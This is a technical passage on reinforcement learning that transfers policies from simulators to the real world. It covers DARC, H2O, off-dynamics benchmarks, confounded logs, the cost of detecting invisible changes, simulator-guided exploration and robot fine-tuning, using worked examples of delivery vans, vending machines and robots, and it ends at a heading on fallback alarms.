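Suppose the data contain 1,000 simulated and 100 real cases of the delivery cart braking on a wet ramp. The cart stops in time in 900 of the simulated cases and 30 of the real ones. If the cart stopped in time, the odds that the case was real are 30 to 900, or 1 to 30. Without knowing the outcome, the odds are 100 to 1,000, or 1 to 10. Dividing 1/30 by 1/10 gives 1/3, which is the real probability of stopping in time, 0.3, divided by the simulated one, 0.9. The correction is $\log(1/3)$, or −1.1. With only the first classifier, which sees the outcome, it would be $\log(1/30)$, or −3.4, mostly because real data are scarcer. In tests on a simulated robot arm, leaving out the second classifier made the results considerably worse.

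Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on three simulated robots that were intact in the simulator but had a crippled joint in the "real" world, which was a second simulation. In a fourth test, an obstacle stopped a running robot from moving backwards. DARC collected a few steps from the changed world during training and used them only to train the classifiers. On three of the four tasks, it matched or beat training directly in the changed world while using a fifth to a tenth as many steps there.

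In the robot arm experiment, the correction was also recorded during the first 100,000 training steps but left out of the reward. It fell steadily because the policy was learning to rely on the joint that would be broken. Once the correction was added to the reward, it rose back to about zero, so the policy had found movements that work whether or not the joint is broken.

### A closed bridge and a faster tunnel

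DARC can handle a structural change that makes simulated events impossible. Suppose the bridge closes for a month, and the real data include a few failed attempts to cross it. The simulated van still crosses in 11 minutes, but the classifiers learn that this no longer happens. DARC therefore penalizes the crossing, and the policy takes the tunnel. This works because the simulator already includes the tunnel route and predicts its result correctly. Eysenbach and colleagues' guarantee depends on the same condition. They prove that DARC's policy is nearly optimal in reality if the best real policy earns about the same return in the simulator.

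DARC can't teach a response to an event that the simulator never produces. Its derivation assumes that every step possible in reality is also possible in the simulator:

$$P_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)>0\;\Rightarrow\;P_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,a)>0$$

This is the *support assumption*. Without it, the policy might be unable to practise the best real behaviour in the simulator. If the city widens the tunnel, as in the earlier example, the simulator never produces the new 6-minute trip, so the policy can't be rewarded for it. DARC also penalizes the simulated 16-minute trip because it doesn't happen in reality, which makes the policy favour the bridge even more.

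A rare event causes a subtler failure. If an accident blocks the bridge on one crossing in 50, an ordinary crossing has a probability of 1 in the simulator and 0.98 in reality. The correction is $\log 0.98$, or about −0.02. It would be the same whether a blocked crossing took one hour or ten, because the simulated van never experiences the blockage. If blocked crossings took ten hours, the bridge would average 22.8 minutes and the tunnel would be better, but DARC would still choose the bridge.

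The obstacle test partly broke the support assumption, because the robot could bounce off the obstacle only in the changed world. DARC still succeeded because the robot earned reward for running in either direction, so it could run forwards, which the simulator allowed. An event missing from the simulator therefore does little harm if good behaviour avoids it, but more if good behaviour has to deal with it, as when a driver has to reverse off a blocked bridge.

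A related limitation, according to Eysenbach and colleagues, is that the simulator's outcomes must be random enough. They found that DARC worked best on tasks the simulated robot could complete in many ways, only some of which conflicted with the real dynamics.

### Learning values from both sources

DARC uses real data only to adjust the simulated rewards. Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *When to Trust Your Simulator*, introduced H2O, which also learns directly from a log of real steps. It trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$. Ordinary training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target $y$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state and action. H2O minimizes

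$$\beta\Big[\log\sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)\,e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[Q]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[(Q-y)^2\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\Big[\tfrac{P_{\text{real}}}{P_{\text{sim}}}(Q-y)^2\Big]$$

The weight $\omega(s,a)$ is large where the simulator's prediction differs most from reality. H2O estimates this difference with the same pair of classifiers as DARC. The bracketed term after $\beta$ lowers the values of state-action pairs with large weights and raises the values of logged actions. In the last term, each simulated step is weighted by the ratio of its probability in reality to its probability in the simulator. On the closed bridge, this ratio is near zero for a simulated crossing, so the policy learns almost nothing from the van's arrival on the other side. The bracketed term also lowers the value of driving onto the bridge.

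Niu and colleagues show that the bracket acts approximately like a change to the reward of

$$-\beta\,\frac{\omega(s,a)-d_{\text{real}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{real}}(s,a)+d_{\text{sim}}(s,a)}$$

where $d_{\text{real}}$ and $d_{\text{sim}}$ are how often the state and action occur in the log and in simulated practice. An action gets a bonus where the log has plenty of data and the mismatch is small. If the log doesn't contain an action at all, the classifiers have no real outcomes to compare with the simulated ones, so the estimated mismatch is a guess.

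H2O has one advantage over DARC after a structural change. If the log includes a driver who met the blockage and reversed off the bridge, H2O can learn from those steps. But the simulator can't provide any more practice at this maneuver, so the policy depends on the few recorded cases, as it would with offline learning alone.

Niu and colleagues tested H2O on a simulated running robot, the HalfCheetah. The simulator had doubled gravity, reduced friction or noisy joints, and the unmodified version served as reality. H2O had the highest return in six of nine comparisons. DARC had the highest in the other three, where the log came partly from an expert policy, but its lead was negligible in two of them. In one setting with doubled gravity, removing the weights on simulated steps cut H2O's return from 6,813 to 4,721, below the 5,774 of a method that used only the log. Making $\omega$ uniform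 lowered it by only about 140 points, so in that test discounting unreal outcomes mattered much more than precisely targeting the push on values.

H2O was also tested on a real two-wheeled robot with legs, using 100,000 steps recorded under human control. The robot's motors have a dead zone, a range of small commands that produce no movement. The simulator left out the dead zone and modelled sliding friction poorly, so its structure was wrong. The H2O policy kept the robot standing steadily, while a policy trained only on the recorded data hit the ground after 12 seconds, and DARC and a policy trained only in simulation failed almost at once. In a second task, with a target speed of 0.2 metres per second, the robot stayed close to that speed under H2O and went almost twice as fast under the policy trained only on recorded data. This is good evidence that a hybrid method can cope with some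 structural errors, though it comes from two tasks on one robot. The dead zone was also present throughout the recording, unlike a fault that appears after deployment.

### A common test for changed dynamics

Lyu and colleagues built the ODRL benchmark because researchers had been testing such methods in their own environments, which made the results hard to compare. In ODRL, the original environment serves as the simulator, and a version with changed friction, gravity, joints, body shape or maze walls serves as the real world.

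Lyu and colleagues tested two walking robots under four kinds of change, a four-legged robot in four altered mazes, and a robot hand with stiffer joints or shorter fingers. In the main experiment, each method could take 1 million steps in the original environment and 100,000 in the changed one. No method was best in every test. PAR, which penalizes simulated steps whose learned representation differs from that of real steps, did best on walking but failed in the mazes and with the hand. DARC was one of only two methods that did comparatively well with the hand.

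No method earned a meaningful return in the altered mazes, which are the tests most like a blocked road. The reward probably contributed, because the robot got one point for reaching the goal and nothing before that. A policy that never reaches the goal learns nothing about which corridors are better. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the failure came from the moved walls and how much from the rare reward.

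A standard algorithm that pooled the steps from both environments without distinguishing them was often competitive, and did well on many kinds of change. Larger changes weren't always harder to handle. Almost every method did well when a four-legged robot's ankle joints were most severely restricted, perhaps because such a robot has other ways to walk, as the robots that recovered from damage did. Returns in the original environment were a poor predictor of returns in the changed one. DARC tended to do relatively well in the original environment and badly in the changed one, while another method, VGDF, showed the opposite pattern.

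### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work uses a harder version of the benchmark with fixed data, typically 1 million recorded steps from the original environment and only 5,000 from the changed one. The table gives average scores per task, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert trained in the changed environment scores 100. DARA is a version of DARC for fixed data.

| Tests | Plain mixing | DARA | Best earlier method | New method |
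|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBODY, 32 gravity and friction tasks | 28.2 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 44.6 |
| LoDADA, 32 gravity and friction tasks | 28.0 | 27.7 | 32.7 | 37.7 |
| TABB, 12 walking and running tasks | 27.2 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 48.7 |
| TABB, 8 robot-hand tasks | 37.6 | 31.5 | 41.7 | 56.7 |

DARA scored lower than plain mixing in all four sets of tests. *MOBODY* suggests this is because the probability ratio used in the correction is no longer well defined when almost no outcome is possible in both worlds, which makes training unstable.

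*MOBODY* also criticizes the strategy of penalizing or discarding unrealistic steps, because a policy trained that way learns mostly from situations in which the two worlds agree, and the best real behaviour may lie elsewhere. It instead learns a model of the changed world and trains the policy in it. The model has two networks that convert actions into an internal code, one for the original world and one for the changed world, and a shared network that predicts the next state from the code. The idea is that the same movement is possible in both worlds but needs different commands.

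MOBODY could therefore use a million steps from the original world to help interpret 5,000 from the changed one. When gravity was five times normal, it averaged 46 on a two-legged walker, although its results varied widely between runs, and every other method scored below 6. A version whose model trained only on the 5,000 new steps scored 4. But with the same gravity on a one-legged hopper, no method scored above 10. MOBODY should also have trouble with events that have no counterpart in the original world, such as a van getting stuck behind a lorry. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also generates extra trajectories for training, using a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators.

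Liu and Long (2026) point out in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (TABB) that two steps can look alike but lead to very different returns. A jumping robot may lift its leg the same way in the simulator and in the changed world, then land safely in one and topple in the other because its upper body is heavier there. TABB therefore compares the future reward a simulated step implies with what a model of the changed world predicts for the same state and action, and it gives less weight to steps where the difference is larger.

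To check this measure, Liu and Long replayed 10,000 simulated steps in the changed world. Steps that TABB rated as worse gave larger errors in estimated value. A standard measure of similarity was unreliable, and for a two-legged walker, the steps it rated as less similar gave smaller errors. On a task where a robot hand with broken joints twirls a pen, TABB scored 84 at the medium level of damage, and the best competing method scored 50. At the hard level, the scores were 40 and 19.

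Xia, Yang and Xu (2026) return to the mazes in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, LoDADA, groups the steps by where they end up, estimates the mismatch in each group, and keeps more of the simulated steps from groups with a small mismatch. It had the highest total score over six altered layouts of a medium-sized maze. However, the real data came from an agent trained in the altered maze and included successful runs to the goal, so the task was much easier than discovering a new route. In another test, LoDADA did poorly when the researchers removed the term that keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the real log. They expect the method to do worse when the two worlds overlap very little or the real data are very sparse.

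*Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* shows theoretically that data from a simulator with slightly different dynamics don't in general reduce the number of real steps needed to learn a good policy, without information about how the dynamics differ. Intuitively, if the simulator's error could be anywhere, finding it can take as much real data as learning the task from scratch. If the size of the difference is known in advance, a suitable method can need fewer real steps. The limit applies to the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the gains in the table.

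### When the log itself is misleading

All these methods treat the recorded data as true. But even a log with no incorrect entries can lead to the wrong conclusion if there is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the actions and their outcomes. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) illustrates this with a choice between two actions, which the delivery cart example can make concrete.

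The cart can go up a hill by route A or route B, and a trip succeeds if the parcel arrives on time. The pavement is dry on two thirds of days and icy on the rest. Route A is better in both conditions:

| | Dry day | Icy day | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/12 (42%) |
| Route B | 1/3 | 1/6 | 5/18 (28%) |

The human operator looks out of the window each morning and takes route B on dry days, saving route A for icy ones because it uses more battery. The log records the route and whether the parcel arrived on time, but not the weather. In 900 trips, the cart takes B on 600 dry days and succeeds 200 times, and takes A on 300 icy days and succeeds 75 times. The logged success rate is therefore 33% for B and 25% for A, and a policy trained on the log picks B, the worse route.

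More data won't help, because a million trips would give the same two percentages. Recording the weather would remove the bias, but it would also show that nobody tried A on a dry day or B on an icy one.

A simulator could fill in those missing cases, but a hybrid method may discard the correct success rates it provides. Suppose the simulator is perfect and draws the weather at random, so that 42% of simulated trips on route A succeed. Only 25% of logged trips on A succeed, so the classifiers would treat simulated successes on A as too frequent. H2O would give those successes a weight of $0.25/0.417=0.6$ and simulated successes on route B a weight of $0.333/0.278=1.2$. These weights replace the simulator's correct success rates with the log's misleading ones.

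The van's records could have the same flaw. If the dispatcher listens to the traffic news and sends the van through the tunnel whenever the bridge is blocked, every bridge crossing in the log will be normal. A simulator without blockages will then match the data, so comparing the two won't reveal that blockages are missing.

### When two sources do worse than one

Linial and colleagues built a benchmark, B4MRL, around four problems that arise when engineers combine logs with simulators:

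- **Modelling error**: the simulator's dynamics are wrong.
- **Partial observability**: the simulator or the log leaves out or blurs part of the state.
- **Action discrepancy**: a command has a different effect in the simulator, where the benchmark adds random noise to it.
- **Confounding**: the log leaves out information that influenced the recorded actions.

They tested H2O and their own hybrid, HyMOPO, which learns a correction to the simulator's predictions and then trains a policy in the corrected model. For the confounding tests, they doubled gravity in the simulator and deleted one variable from the HalfCheetah robot's log, which the policy that produced the log had used to choose its actions. Each cell in the table gives the score for deleting a variable that causes weak confounding, then the score for one that causes strong confounding. A policy trained only in the simulator scored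 about 35 throughout. TD3-BC is an offline method that uses only the log and stays close to the recorded actions.

| Source of the log | TD3-BC (log only) | H2O | HyMOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 11.7 → 9.0 | 34.2 → 31.0 | 31.5 → 30.1 |
| Medium policy | 48.2 → 46.1 | 54.3 → 34.5 | 75.2 → 35.2 |
| Medium policy's training history | 44.6 → 41.6 | 49.9 → 22.7 | 66.5 → 37.1 |
| Medium and expert policies | 91.4 → 74.3 | 34.3 → 18.7 | 99.3 → 27.0 |

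With weak confounding, HyMOPO did better than training on either source alone in three of the four rows. With strong confounding, both hybrids did worse than the better single source in every row. On the log with expert data, H2O scored 18.7 and HyMOPO 27.0, while TD3-BC scored 74.3 from the log alone. Training in the simulator alone also did better than either hybrid. TD3-BC probably did well because it mostly imitates the recorded behaviour, which was good, and so relies less on estimates of what would happen after other actions.

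Confounding doesn't explain all the failures. H2O did badly on the expert data even with weak confounding, and had been weakest on such data in Niu and colleagues' own tests. Linial and colleagues also found cases without any confounding where hybrids did worse than training on a single source. When the simulator gave noisy observations and the log came from a random policy, both hybrids scored lower than training in the simulator alone. When the log included expert data and the simulator's observations were incomplete, HyMOPO did worse than training on the log alone, and H2O did worse than training on either source. The scores are averages of only three runs on one robot, but many of the differences are probably too large to be due to chance.

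An engineer who combines simulated and recorded real experience should also train a policy on each source alone and compare the three policies. The comparison needs real trials or another trustworthy test, because returns in a faulty simulator can't establish which policy works best on the real system.

### How far these benchmarks test structural error

Most of the modelling errors in B4MRL are wrong parameters. The robot is simulated with double gravity or 0.3 times the normal friction, and in a driving task the number of vehicles on the road differs. Much of ODRL is similar, and newer work such as *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) still tests on changes in gravity, friction and body shape. Neither benchmark includes a calibrated simulator as a baseline, so the results don't show whether a hybrid method is better than fitting parameters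 such as gravity to the real data.

These tests are still relevant to structural error because DARC and H2O use only the steps, never the simulator's parameters. They treat a wrong step the same way whether a wrong number or a missing rule caused it, so their success with doubled gravity should carry over to structural errors that affect the steps in a similar way, such as a wrong formula for air drag.

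The result from doubled gravity is less likely to carry over to a crash on a bridge. Doubled gravity slightly alters almost every step, so it can be detected from a few thousand real steps recorded almost anywhere. A crash completely alters a few of the van's steps and leaves nearly all the others unchanged, so those few can easily be missing from a small log. Xia and colleagues tested something closer to a crash by adding different amounts of noise to different parts of the simulated data, and their method, LoDADA, scored 29% higher than the best rival. But their real data were a random sample of ordinary running and contained no rare event.

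The benchmarks also combine changes that remove possible movements with changes that add them. A stiff joint mainly removes movements, and a penalty on simulated movements can account for that. ODRL's altered mazes have new openings as well as new walls, and a robot can't practise going through an opening that its simulator shows as a wall. A clearer test would measure the two kinds of change separately and include events that require a response the robot can't practise in the simulator.

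Finally, the real data in these benchmarks come from the world in which the policy will be tested. ODRL supplies 5,000 recorded steps from a robot whose joint is already broken, or 10,000 from a maze whose walls have already moved. The van has no such data when a lorry overturns, because its log was recorded before the crash.

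## Collecting the real data that would reveal a change

A policy that keeps running after a change collects new data, but only about the actions it takes. The van's next trip over the bridge will reveal a crash there. But if the city has widened the tunnel, somebody has to send a van through it to find out, and the old simulator predicts that the trip will waste five minutes.

Parikh and colleagues study when such a trial is worth running. Their examples are shops and vending machines, but anyone who deploys a policy trained in a simulator fitted to old data faces the same problem.

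### Visible and invisible changes

If a shop stocks 10 sandwiches every morning and sells out, its sales records will show a fall in demand to 6 but not a rise to 30.

A change matters to the operator when it makes a different action best. Such a change is *visible* if the data the deployed policy collects reveal the new best action, and *invisible* otherwise. The same change can be visible under one policy and invisible under another. If a tunnel is widened and becomes the best route, a van that always takes the bridge will collect no data showing this, but one that takes the tunnel every Friday will do so within a week.

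Whether the data reveal a change also depends on what the operator already knows. Suppose a shop knows that customers want 5 sandwiches on quiet days, 10 on normal days and 20 on busy days, and that only the mix of days can change. If it stocks 10, it sells 5 on quiet days and 10 on all others, so it can work out the share of quiet days from average sales, but not how many of the other days are normal or busy. Average sales are 9 if 20% of days are quiet, 70% normal and 10% busy. They are also 9 if 20% are quiet, 10% normal and 70% busy, although the shop should order far more in that case. If every day were either quiet or busy, the shop could work out the full mix from average sales, and so whether a larger order would be more profitable, without ever placing one.

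Parikh and colleagues prove more generally that the data determine the mix when the actions already tried give enough independent equations to solve for every share. Even when they don't, the same order may be best under all the remaining mixes, and then the shop needs no trial. This reasoning relies on knowing how each order sells on each kind of day. If that relation has changed, the fitted mix is only a compromise, like any calibration of a simulator with the wrong structure.

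### What an unnoticed change costs

Suppose a larger order would earn the shop £10 a day less than its usual order, but the difference shifts by 10p a day in the larger order's favour. The two orders earn the same on day 100, and after that the larger order earns more. If the shop keeps its usual order, it has missed £505 of profit by day 200 and £2,010 by day 300. Doubling the time since day 100 roughly quadruples the total loss, because the number of days and the average daily loss both double.

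Parikh and colleagues prove this for a slightly different case, in which the untried action improves only while nobody uses it, as a fishing ground might recover while the boats go elsewhere. Let its advantage grow by $D$ per period from period $T_0$, when the two actions are level. A policy that switches at period $t_s$ keeps an advantage of $D(t_s-T_0)$ in each of the $T+1-t_s$ periods that remain. The product is largest when the switch comes halfway, so never switching loses at least

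$$D\left(\frac{T+1-T_0}{2}\right)^2-\frac{D}{4}$$

compared with the best plan fixed in advance. The small last term allows for whole periods. Frequent recalibration doesn't reduce this loss, because of the lock-in described earlier.

The total loss grows with the square of time because the drift continues. If the tunnel becomes faster overnight and then stays the same, the van loses five minutes on every trip, and its total loss grows only in proportion to time.

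### Four ways to respond

Parikh and colleagues compare four strategies:

- Keep the original policy and never recalibrate.
- Recalibrate the simulator from the deployed policy's own data, and update the policy to match.
- Explore, which means trying other actions at any site whenever the data suggest it, with no end date.
- Experiment, which means trying other actions at random on a sample of sites, for a period fixed in advance.

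The strategies differ in their budget, which is how much predicted loss the operator accepts. Keeping the policy and recalibrating have a budget of zero, experiments have a finite budget, and exploration has no limit. Before a trial, the current simulator estimates how much reward will be lost. If the shop's simulator predicts that five extra sandwiches will go to waste at £2 each, a one-day trial in one shop has a predicted cost of £10, and a budget of £100 covers ten of them. If the simulator is right, the expected real loss from an experiment stays within the budget, but if it is wrong, the loss can exceed the budget by an amount that depends on the simulator's errors.

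If nothing has changed and the simulator is exact, no strategy can beat the original policy. If a visible change has left the system in a new stable condition, recalibration is enough. A trial can help when the change is invisible, or when the system keeps drifting and recalibration lags behind. For example, if a simulator gives equal weight to 150 days of old records and 50 days of new ones, its estimate has moved only a quarter of the way from the old value to the new one. Giving old records less weight would shorten this lag without a trial.

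The value of a trial also depends on how many later decisions it can improve. Suppose the van's operator thinks there is a 1% chance that the tunnel now takes 6 minutes. A trial trip probably wastes 5 minutes, but if the tunnel is faster, the van saves 5 minutes on that trip and on every later one. The trial saves time on average only if the improvement lasts for at least 100 trips, or about ten days for one van. A firm with forty vans makes that many trips in a morning, so a trial by one van is worthwhile even if the improvement lasts only that long. This is the main reason to experiment on a sample, though the other sites must resemble the sample and not interfere with one another.

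### Why detection always costs something

In two hypothetical cities, the bridge takes 11 minutes. The tunnel still takes 16 minutes in one city but now takes 6 in the other. A van that always uses the bridge produces the same log in both, so any alarm based on that log will go off equally often in both. Only a tunnel trip can distinguish the cities, and in the unchanged city each tunnel trip wastes 5 minutes.

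Parikh and colleagues turn this into a bound for any alarm:

$$P_{\text{changed}}(\text{alarm})-P_{\text{unchanged}}(\text{alarm})\;\le\;P_{\text{unchanged}}(\text{at least one trial})$$

To detect 90% of such changes with a 5% false-alarm rate, an operator must therefore run a trial with at least 85% probability even when nothing has changed. For the van, the expected loss is at least 4.25 minutes. When outcomes are noisy, one trial is seldom enough, and the expected loss is higher.

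A tight budget limits detection in the same way. If each wrong order costs at least £20 and the operator allows £1 of predicted loss at each of 12 reviews, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 60 percentage points.

The argument assumes that nothing else in the record shows the change. If a shop assistant notes down every customer who leaves without a sandwich, the notes will show the rise in demand without the shop having to place a larger order. A new observation, such as the traffic report in the bridge example, may therefore take fewer resources than a trial.

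### A fleet of vending machines

To compare the strategies, Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days. Each day the operator chose one of six order quantities for each machine. Demand could fall in one corner zone and rise beyond the usual stock in another. Ordinary sales reveal the fall but not the rise. The researchers varied the speed of the change, the balance between the fall and the rise, and whether demand also rose in the other seven zones.

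They also varied the cost of a mistake. When unsold items stayed saleable for four more days, no strategy gained more than 4% over keeping the original policy, which already kept the machines nearly full. The table covers the expensive case, in which unsold items lasted one more day and cost more to store and throw away. It shows each strategy's total reward relative to keeping the original policy when the corner change was entirely a rise in demand. Of the two forms of exploration in the table, *UCB* gives a bonus to actions with little data, and *Thompson sampling* acts on a random draw from the plausible estimates.

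| Change in demand | Recalibrate | UCB | Thompson sampling | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.7% | −26.4% | −94.7% | −1.1% |
| Corner only | +16.0% | −5.4% | −42.4% | +11.1% |
| Most of the fleet | +50.9% | +34.8% | +49.7% | +72.0% |

Recalibration did surprisingly well even though the records contained no larger orders. Its model already specified how every order would sell under low, medium and high demand, so recalibration only had to estimate the mix. After a corner change, all the mixes that fitted the data led to the same orders. A real operator wouldn't know these relations exactly, so recalibration would probably do worse in practice.

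When most of the fleet changed, the experiment's advantage came from speed. Its lead over recalibration was greatest, at 21%, when half of the change took about three weeks. The lead was at most 5% at the slowest rate of change and the two fastest. The method also weighted each observation from a trial eight times as heavily as an ordinary one, which may account for some of the lead. Thompson sampling did best when the change was slowest.

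Exploration was risky when few machines had changed. In a smaller fleet of 27 machines, each strategy started with 30 days' profit, paid a daily fee of 90% of the average profit, and went bankrupt if its balance stayed negative for ten days in a row. With changes only in the corners, UCB went bankrupt in 86% of runs and Thompson sampling in 41%, compared with 12% for the experiment and 7% for recalibration. When most of the fleet changed, the rates were between 20% and 26%.

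The simulator was useful for deciding whether to run a trial and estimating what it would cost. It was less useful for choosing among trials, since a random choice did about as well as the simulator's ranking when most of the fleet changed. This evidence all comes from one simulated business, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a real one would gain.

### Learning to explore in the simulator

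A robot may need some skill to reach situations where it can collect useful data. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, propose learning that skill in the simulator. They assume that no parameter setting makes the simulator match the real robot, so a policy trained in simulation to do the task may fail on the real robot. Collecting useful data usually requires less precision than doing the task. A robot that can't push an object to the right place may still be able to touch it and record how it moves.

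Their method has four steps:

1. In the simulator, train a set of exploration policies that together reach as many different situations as possible.
2. Run them on the real system, with each run following one policy up to some step and then taking random actions.
3. Fit a task policy to the real data.
4. Test it on the real system against the policy trained for the task in the simulator, and keep the better one.

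An artificial example, the *combination lock*, shows the benefit. At each step the learner presses left or right, and it must press left 20 times in a row to get the real reward. The simulator gets the last transition wrong, so the best policy in the simulator always presses right. Pressing buttons at random finds the real reward about once in a million attempts, and adding a few random presses to the simulator's best policy works even less often. But the earlier presses have the same effects in the simulator and the real system, so an exploration policy trained in the simulator to reach the end of the left-hand path gets there on its first real run.

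As the lock gets longer, the number of real attempts needed grows exponentially for these simple methods, but only polynomially for exploration policies. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove this exponential gain under several conditions. In both worlds, a limited number of features must be enough to describe the transitions. Some policy must be able to reach every feature in the simulator, and the learner's model must be able to represent the values it needs. The mismatch must also be small:

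$$\epsilon_{\text{sim}}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda^*}{64\,d\,H\,A^3}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ is the largest total-variation distance between the simulated and real predictions over all states and actions. An episode has $H$ steps with $A$ actions available at each, $d$ is the number of features, and $\lambda^*$ measures how easily simulated policies reach the feature that is hardest to reach.

This condition is very strict. Since $\lambda^*$ can't exceed $1/d$, even a problem with two features and two actions requires a mismatch below $1/(2048H)$, or about 0.00005 for a ten-step episode. By the simulation lemma, a policy trained in a simulator that accurate is already within 0.05% of the maximum return of the best real policy. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a small remaining shortfall can be removed efficiently, not that a policy that fails outright can be fixed. It doesn't apply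 to a closed bridge, where the mismatch is 1. Its bound on the number of real runs also grows with the sixteenth power of the episode's length, which is polynomial but far from practical.

The comparison also covers only methods that explore at random. Other algorithms can learn such tasks efficiently without a simulator, but they typically need computations that are rarely feasible in practice.

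The experiments are better evidence about structural error. A real robot arm had to push a 75-millimetre puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. Policies trained for this in simulation failed on the real arm, even when the simulation randomized friction. The team trained 15 exploration policies, rewarding each for making progress on the task and for behaving differently from the others. With real data from these policies, the robot learned the task in all six runs. Training the original task policy further on the real arm, using only its own data, failed in all six runs. That policy rarely pushed the puck usefully, so it collected little data to learn from.

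Six runs of one task is a small sample, but the difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The team found a similar advantage in simulated tests, including one where a robot hammered a nail whose position and stiffness were well outside the training range. In all these tests, the real dynamics stayed the same while the robot learned.

### Later work on real robots

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, applied a related idea to five real tasks: hammering, inserting a part and three kinds of pushing. Policies transferred directly from the simulator failed on all five. Yin and colleagues say that no parameter values make the simulator accurate for contact as violent as a hammer blow. Their method needed up to ten times fewer real samples than other fine-tuning methods.

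It keeps the value function learned in the simulator, $V_{\text{sim}}$. On the real robot, the policy learns to maximize the reward over a few steps plus the simulator's estimate of the future reward from the state it reaches. Ignoring discounting, this is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t+V_{\text{sim}}(s_H)$$

where $H$ is now the length of this short look-ahead. The robot learns in simulation that the hammer should approach the nail, and learns from real data which movements bring it there.

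This works when the simulator gets details wrong but still ranks the situations correctly, and a closed bridge makes the ranking wrong. Suppose the van looks three minutes ahead. If it waits at the closed bridge, it loses 3 points, and the simulator predicts it will lose another 11 crossing, for a total of 14. It would lose 16 by taking the tunnel, so it goes to the bridge. It would choose the tunnel only if it looked more than five minutes ahead.

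Learning on real robots has become more practical. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 real training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car. Before training on the real robot, the arm could find a cube but often failed to grasp it, partly because the simulator left out some of the contact between cube and gripper. After about ten minutes of real training, including resets, it succeeded almost every time.

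They also found that simply continuing to train a policy that was first trained in a simulator can destroy what it has learned. The value network still reflects the simulator, so it overrates some actions. The policy then favours those actions and enters unfamiliar states, where the value estimates are even worse. To prevent this, the team mixed older data with the new data at first, or collected some real runs before changing the policy. They also updated the value network 20 times for each policy update and made the policy updates smaller. When they updated both networks equally often at the same learning rate, none of the three robots improved. People still had to reset the robots and keep them safe.

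*SimLauncher* (2025) uses a policy trained in simulation to explore in the real world and to supply example runs for training the value network. These methods all improve a policy on a task that stays the same during training, and don't test what happens when the dynamics change again.

### Testing a simulator on live fish

A deliberate trial can also show which of several simulators has the best structure. In *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (Hocke, Gerken and colleagues, 2026), a robotic fish had to lead a live guppy to a series of places in a tank. The researchers trained one policy in each of four simulators. In one, the simulated fish always followed the robot. Two used hand-written rules of attraction and alignment, and the fourth used a neural network trained on recordings of guppies.

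Each policy learned its task in simulation, then led real fish in 18 trials of 15 minutes. The team compared the numbers of goals reached in simulation and reality using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match the other. The gap was 51 goals for the simulator with the constant follower, 35 and 30 for the two with hand-written rules, and 8 for the one with the neural network. The policy trained with the constant follower had learned to swim straight to the goal and wait, which works only if the fish always follows.

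Such a trial tests a simulator in the situations that its own policy leads to, where errors do the most damage. Recordings of fish swimming without the robot may contain few of those situations. The trials also showed that none of the four simulators reproduced the long periods when real guppies stay still, so choosing the best of the four would not fix that error.

### When the change is sudden

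None of these methods would help much in the 90 minutes after a lorry overturns on the bridge, because the van might make only one or two crossings in that time. The main experimental strategy in the vending-machine study involved reviewing data every 28 days, and even the robot arm needed ten minutes and somebody to put the cube back.

A trial's findings must also stay true long enough to be useful. In the smaller vending-machine fleet, the experiment beat recalibration by 25% after a single lasting change. The lead fell to 9% when the change reversed every 512 days and to 2% when it reversed every 256 days, and it disappeared when the change reversed every 128 days.

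A sudden structural change also makes the losses from a trial hard to predict. On the morning of the crash, the old simulator predicts that the tunnel will take five minutes longer than the bridge, when in fact it would save well over an hour. An error in the other direction could be dangerous, because a trial that looks nearly harmless in the simulator might wreck a damaged robot or send more cars into a jam.

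The positive guarantees fail here too, because a sudden shock exceeds both Parikh and colleagues' limit on drift and Wagenmaker and colleagues' limit on the mismatch. The argument that detecting an invisible change requires some sacrifice still holds, because it doesn't depend on how fast the change happens.

Many sudden changes are visible. A blocked bridge or a dead motor affects actions the policy is already taking, so the operator doesn't need a deliberate trial to discover it. The difficulty is finding a good response before the damage is done. Deliberate trials are better suited to lasting changes that the policy would otherwise miss, such as a faster tunnel or a gradual rise in demand.

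Operators can also stage a sudden event in advance. A city could close one lane on a quiet Sunday and record how drivers react, and an engineer could disable a robot's joint in the laboratory. These trials supply real data for the state the simulator lacks, without the pressure of an emergency. They cover only events somebody has thought of, so a deployed policy still needs a safe fallback for the rest.

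## Stopping or asking for help in an unfamiliar situation

A *fallback* is a simple action that replaces the policy's choice when the policy has become unreliable. The delivery cart might brake and wait, or send a picture to a human operator and ask what to do. An *alarm* is the rule that triggers the fallback.

The fallback must also work after the dynamics change. A cart can still brake if its motor dies, but not if its brakes fail, and an aircraft with a jammed rudder has no safe way to stop.

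### An alarm that adds up prediction errors

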